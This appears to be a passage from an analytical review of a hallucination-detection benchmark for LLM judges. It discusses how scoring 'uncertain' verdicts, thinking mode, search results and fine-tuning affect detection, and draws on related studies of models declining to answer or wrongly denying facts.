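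| Judge | HALUREAL accuracy | HALUREAL: right / uncertain / wrong | HALUREAL span F1 | HALUFAKE: flagged / uncertain / passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 77 / 17 / 7 | 73.0 | 7 / 93 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 81 / 1 / 18 | 60.1 | 88 / 12 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 68 / 9 / 24 | 47.0 | 58 / 42 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 63 / 16 / 21 | 42.9 | 8 / 92 / 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 38 / 56 / 7 | 42.6 | 93 / 7 / 0 |
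| Qwen3-235B | 61.8 | 48 / 27 / 25 | 28.3 | 15 / 85 / 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1 | 49 / 18 / 33 | 22.4 | 43 / 55 / 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 54 / 0 / 46 | 25.4 | 95 / 2 / 3 |

The Gemini and GPT models ran with some reasoning, so these aren't all scores for judges that answer at once.

GPT-5 Mini was wrong about only 7% of the texts in HALUREAL, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its accuracy looks mediocre mainly because it often declined to give a verdict. GPT-5.4 has a higher accuracy, but it was wrong three times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

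On HALUFAKE, the top six judges in the table never accepted an invented English text. Their published recall still ranges from 53.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 96.7% for GPT-5 Mini, entirely because some answered "uncertain" where others answered "true".

The prompt encourages "uncertain" verdicts on this set. The last of its three solved examples is a sentence about a regional novelist, Marcus Halloway, winning the Greater Yorkshire Literary Prize, and the verdict given as correct is "uncertain". A judge that follows this example when it reads about the Kingdom of Virell gets half a point, but it would get a full point for answering "true". The study treats the stronger models' readiness to express uncertainty as a sign of self-awareness, so low recall on HALUFAKE isn't necessarily a weakness.

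Finding and correcting the wrong words was much harder than judging whether a text contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 86% of the errors it found in English texts, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B. Memory for facts probably accounts for much of the difference. Models that wrote more factually accurate descriptions in Chinese also tended to be better at locating errors in Chinese texts, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models.

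### Thinking mode and the fact about Samsung

The researchers turned thinking mode on and off in five Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. They plot the average changes but describe only the direction of those changes in the text. On HALUREAL, thinking helped the judges find and correct the wrong words. On HALUFAKE, it raised recall and reduced the share of "uncertain" verdicts.

One published case shows how thinking can help. A text about Samsung TV Plus, a streaming service, mentions "its integration with the webOS operating system", where the original said Tizen. Without thinking, the judge got the verdict wrong. With thinking, it wrote that LG uses webOS and that Samsung's smart TVs run Tizen. From this it reached the right verdict, identified the wrong word and corrected it.

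Nothing in the prompt mentions which company uses which system, so the model must already have learned this. Thinking gave it a chance to recall the fact and compare it with the text, as chain-of-thought may have done for GPT-4 on FELM.

### Did the judges raise more false alarms?

The result on HALUFAKE is less clearly an improvement. Because an "uncertain" answer earns half a point, recall rises only if the number of flagged texts grows by more than the number of accepted ones. Suppose Qwen3-14B, with a recall of about 71% on the English texts, became certain about 30 more texts in every 100. If it flagged half of them and accepted the other half, recall would stay at 71%. If it flagged all 30, recall would rise to 86%. The reported increase therefore means that thinking mostly led to new flags.

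Every text in HALUFAKE is invented, so every flag is correct, and a judge that flagged anything unfamiliar would score 100%. To test whether thinking makes judges do this, the researchers would have needed accurate texts about equally unfamiliar subjects.

HALUREAL does contain sound texts, which offers some reassurance about false alarms. The span score counts anything the judge marks in a sound text as an error, so a large increase in false alarms would have lowered it. In another published case, the judge accepted a correct sentence about a 2014 crime film only with thinking on. But the span score can still rise if a judge finds many more real errors while raising somewhat more false alarms, and the study did not measure a false-positive rate. The researchers also chose the published cases to show thinking correcting a verdict, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often thinking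 makes a correct verdict wrong.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although it tested question answering rather than detection. It used 300 questions about features of the video game *Minecraft* that the game's wiki documented only after a cut-off date in March 2025. A model without that information should answer "I don't know". The features are real, so a model that denies they exist makes the same kind of mistake as a judge that flags a sound text.

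Their models include the five from the HaluCheck test. When given no documents, these five admitted not knowing on an average of 35% of questions without thinking and 16% with it. Thakur and colleagues also compared each model's responses to the same question with and without thinking. Across the five models' 1,472 pairs of responses, thinking changed an admission into a denial in 228 and a denial into an admission in 20.

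One question was about copper horse armor, which appeared on the wiki in July 2025. Even with passages from the older wiki in its prompt, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode replied that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. A judge that reasoned this way would flag a correct text about it.

The prompt may be part of the problem, because it didn't mention that the game might have changed since the models' training. A detection prompt with an "uncertain" option and an example of its use may reduce such denials. The tendency also extends beyond *Minecraft* and Qwen3. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them decline 24% less often on average across 20 datasets of questions they should decline to answer.

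### Search results in the prompt

For the search test, the researchers added results from a commercial search service to the prompts of the same five Qwen3 models. The models got better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations, and they answered "uncertain" less often. The weaker models improved most, but some still did worse with search than the best models did without it.

The texts in HALUREAL are probably easier to check by search than most, because many are altered Wikipedia passages. A search can return the original article, and the judge then only has to spot the differences. An ordinary model response often has no such original.

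HALUFAKE favours search for a different reason. A search for the Kingdom of Virell should find nothing relevant, and a judge that treats this as proof of fabrication will always be right on HALUFAKE. In HALLMARK, where many of the references were real, the same inference produced false alarms. The lower rate of "uncertain" verdicts with search is therefore hard to interpret, as it is with thinking.

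### What the fine-tuned judges learned

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. They trained on three kinds of data (Chinese texts, English texts and English agent records), with 2,500 hallucinated items and 2,500 items without hallucinations for each kind. None of these items appeared in the test set. Both models got better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations on HaluCheck.

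On other benchmarks, the fine-tuned models did much better than before fine-tuning on C-Faith, which is in Chinese, but worse on English answers based on HaluEval and on AgentHallu, a set of 693 agent records. The researchers suspect that their training data differed too much from the last two benchmarks.

They attribute the gains on HaluCheck mainly to a better grasp of hallucination patterns, since the training and test items share no facts. The drop in English suggests that some of those patterns are specific to HaluCheck. A model can learn how altered Wikipedia passages tend to read without getting better at recognizing false answers to questions.

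The fine-tuned models also used a different prompt, with no examples and no "uncertain" option. Unless the untrained models got the same prompt, the gains on HaluCheck partly reflect that change. "Uncertain" answers earn half a point, so removing the option can change a model's score considerably.

### Untested strategies and combinations

The study directly tests only one of the four prompting methods, adding evidence. All the judges that weren't fine-tuned saw the same three examples, so the study doesn't show how a bare instruction performs or how much the examples affected the results. The researchers tested reasoning only as thinking mode. Their prompt asks for a structured verdict without explanations, which is almost the opposite of a chain-of-thought request.

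The study also reports results for thinking and search separately, so it can't show how well they work together. Their benefits could overlap, since a search would also have revealed that Samsung uses Tizen. Thinking could also make search more useful by helping a judge recognize when a search result doesn't settle the question.

Thakur and colleagues did test the two together. The table averages the published scores for the five shared Qwen3 models. The test included 700 questions that the older wiki could answer, as well as the 300 about new features. With retrieval, each model received five passages from that wiki.

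| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing, no passages | 35.0% | 16.3% |
| Admitted not knowing, five passages | 47.1% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions, no passages | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions, five passages | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Thinking made these models admit ignorance less often without passages, but more often with them. With passages, it changed 225 unsupported answers into admissions of ignorance and only 41 admissions into unsupported answers. This may be because the models could check the passages for the needed fact and find it missing. Similarly, *HalluClean*'s planning and reasoning caused far fewer false alarms once the judge had background knowledge.

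The benefit may be specific to Qwen3. In seven models from other families or later Qwen versions, thinking lowered the share of admissions by an average of 11.6 points even with passages. HaluCheck's tests of thinking and search used only Qwen3 models, so those results may not apply to other judges either.

Letting models request up to two more rounds of retrieval didn't help with missing knowledge. Across all 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, it lowered the average share of admissions from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

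*Think Before You Link* (2026) found that thinking and retrieval also complement each other in entity linking, the task of deciding which person, place or thing a name refers to. On rare names, thinking made little difference without retrieval and a much larger one with it. The thinking models also searched less, 1.0 to 2.2 times per item compared with 3.2 to 5.2 for the others. But the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did better without retrieval.

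None of this directly tests hallucination detection with both thinking and search. A direct test could use HaluCheck and give each judge the same texts with thinking on and off, and with and without search results. To measure false alarms properly, it would need correct texts about obscure or recent subjects alongside the invented ones.
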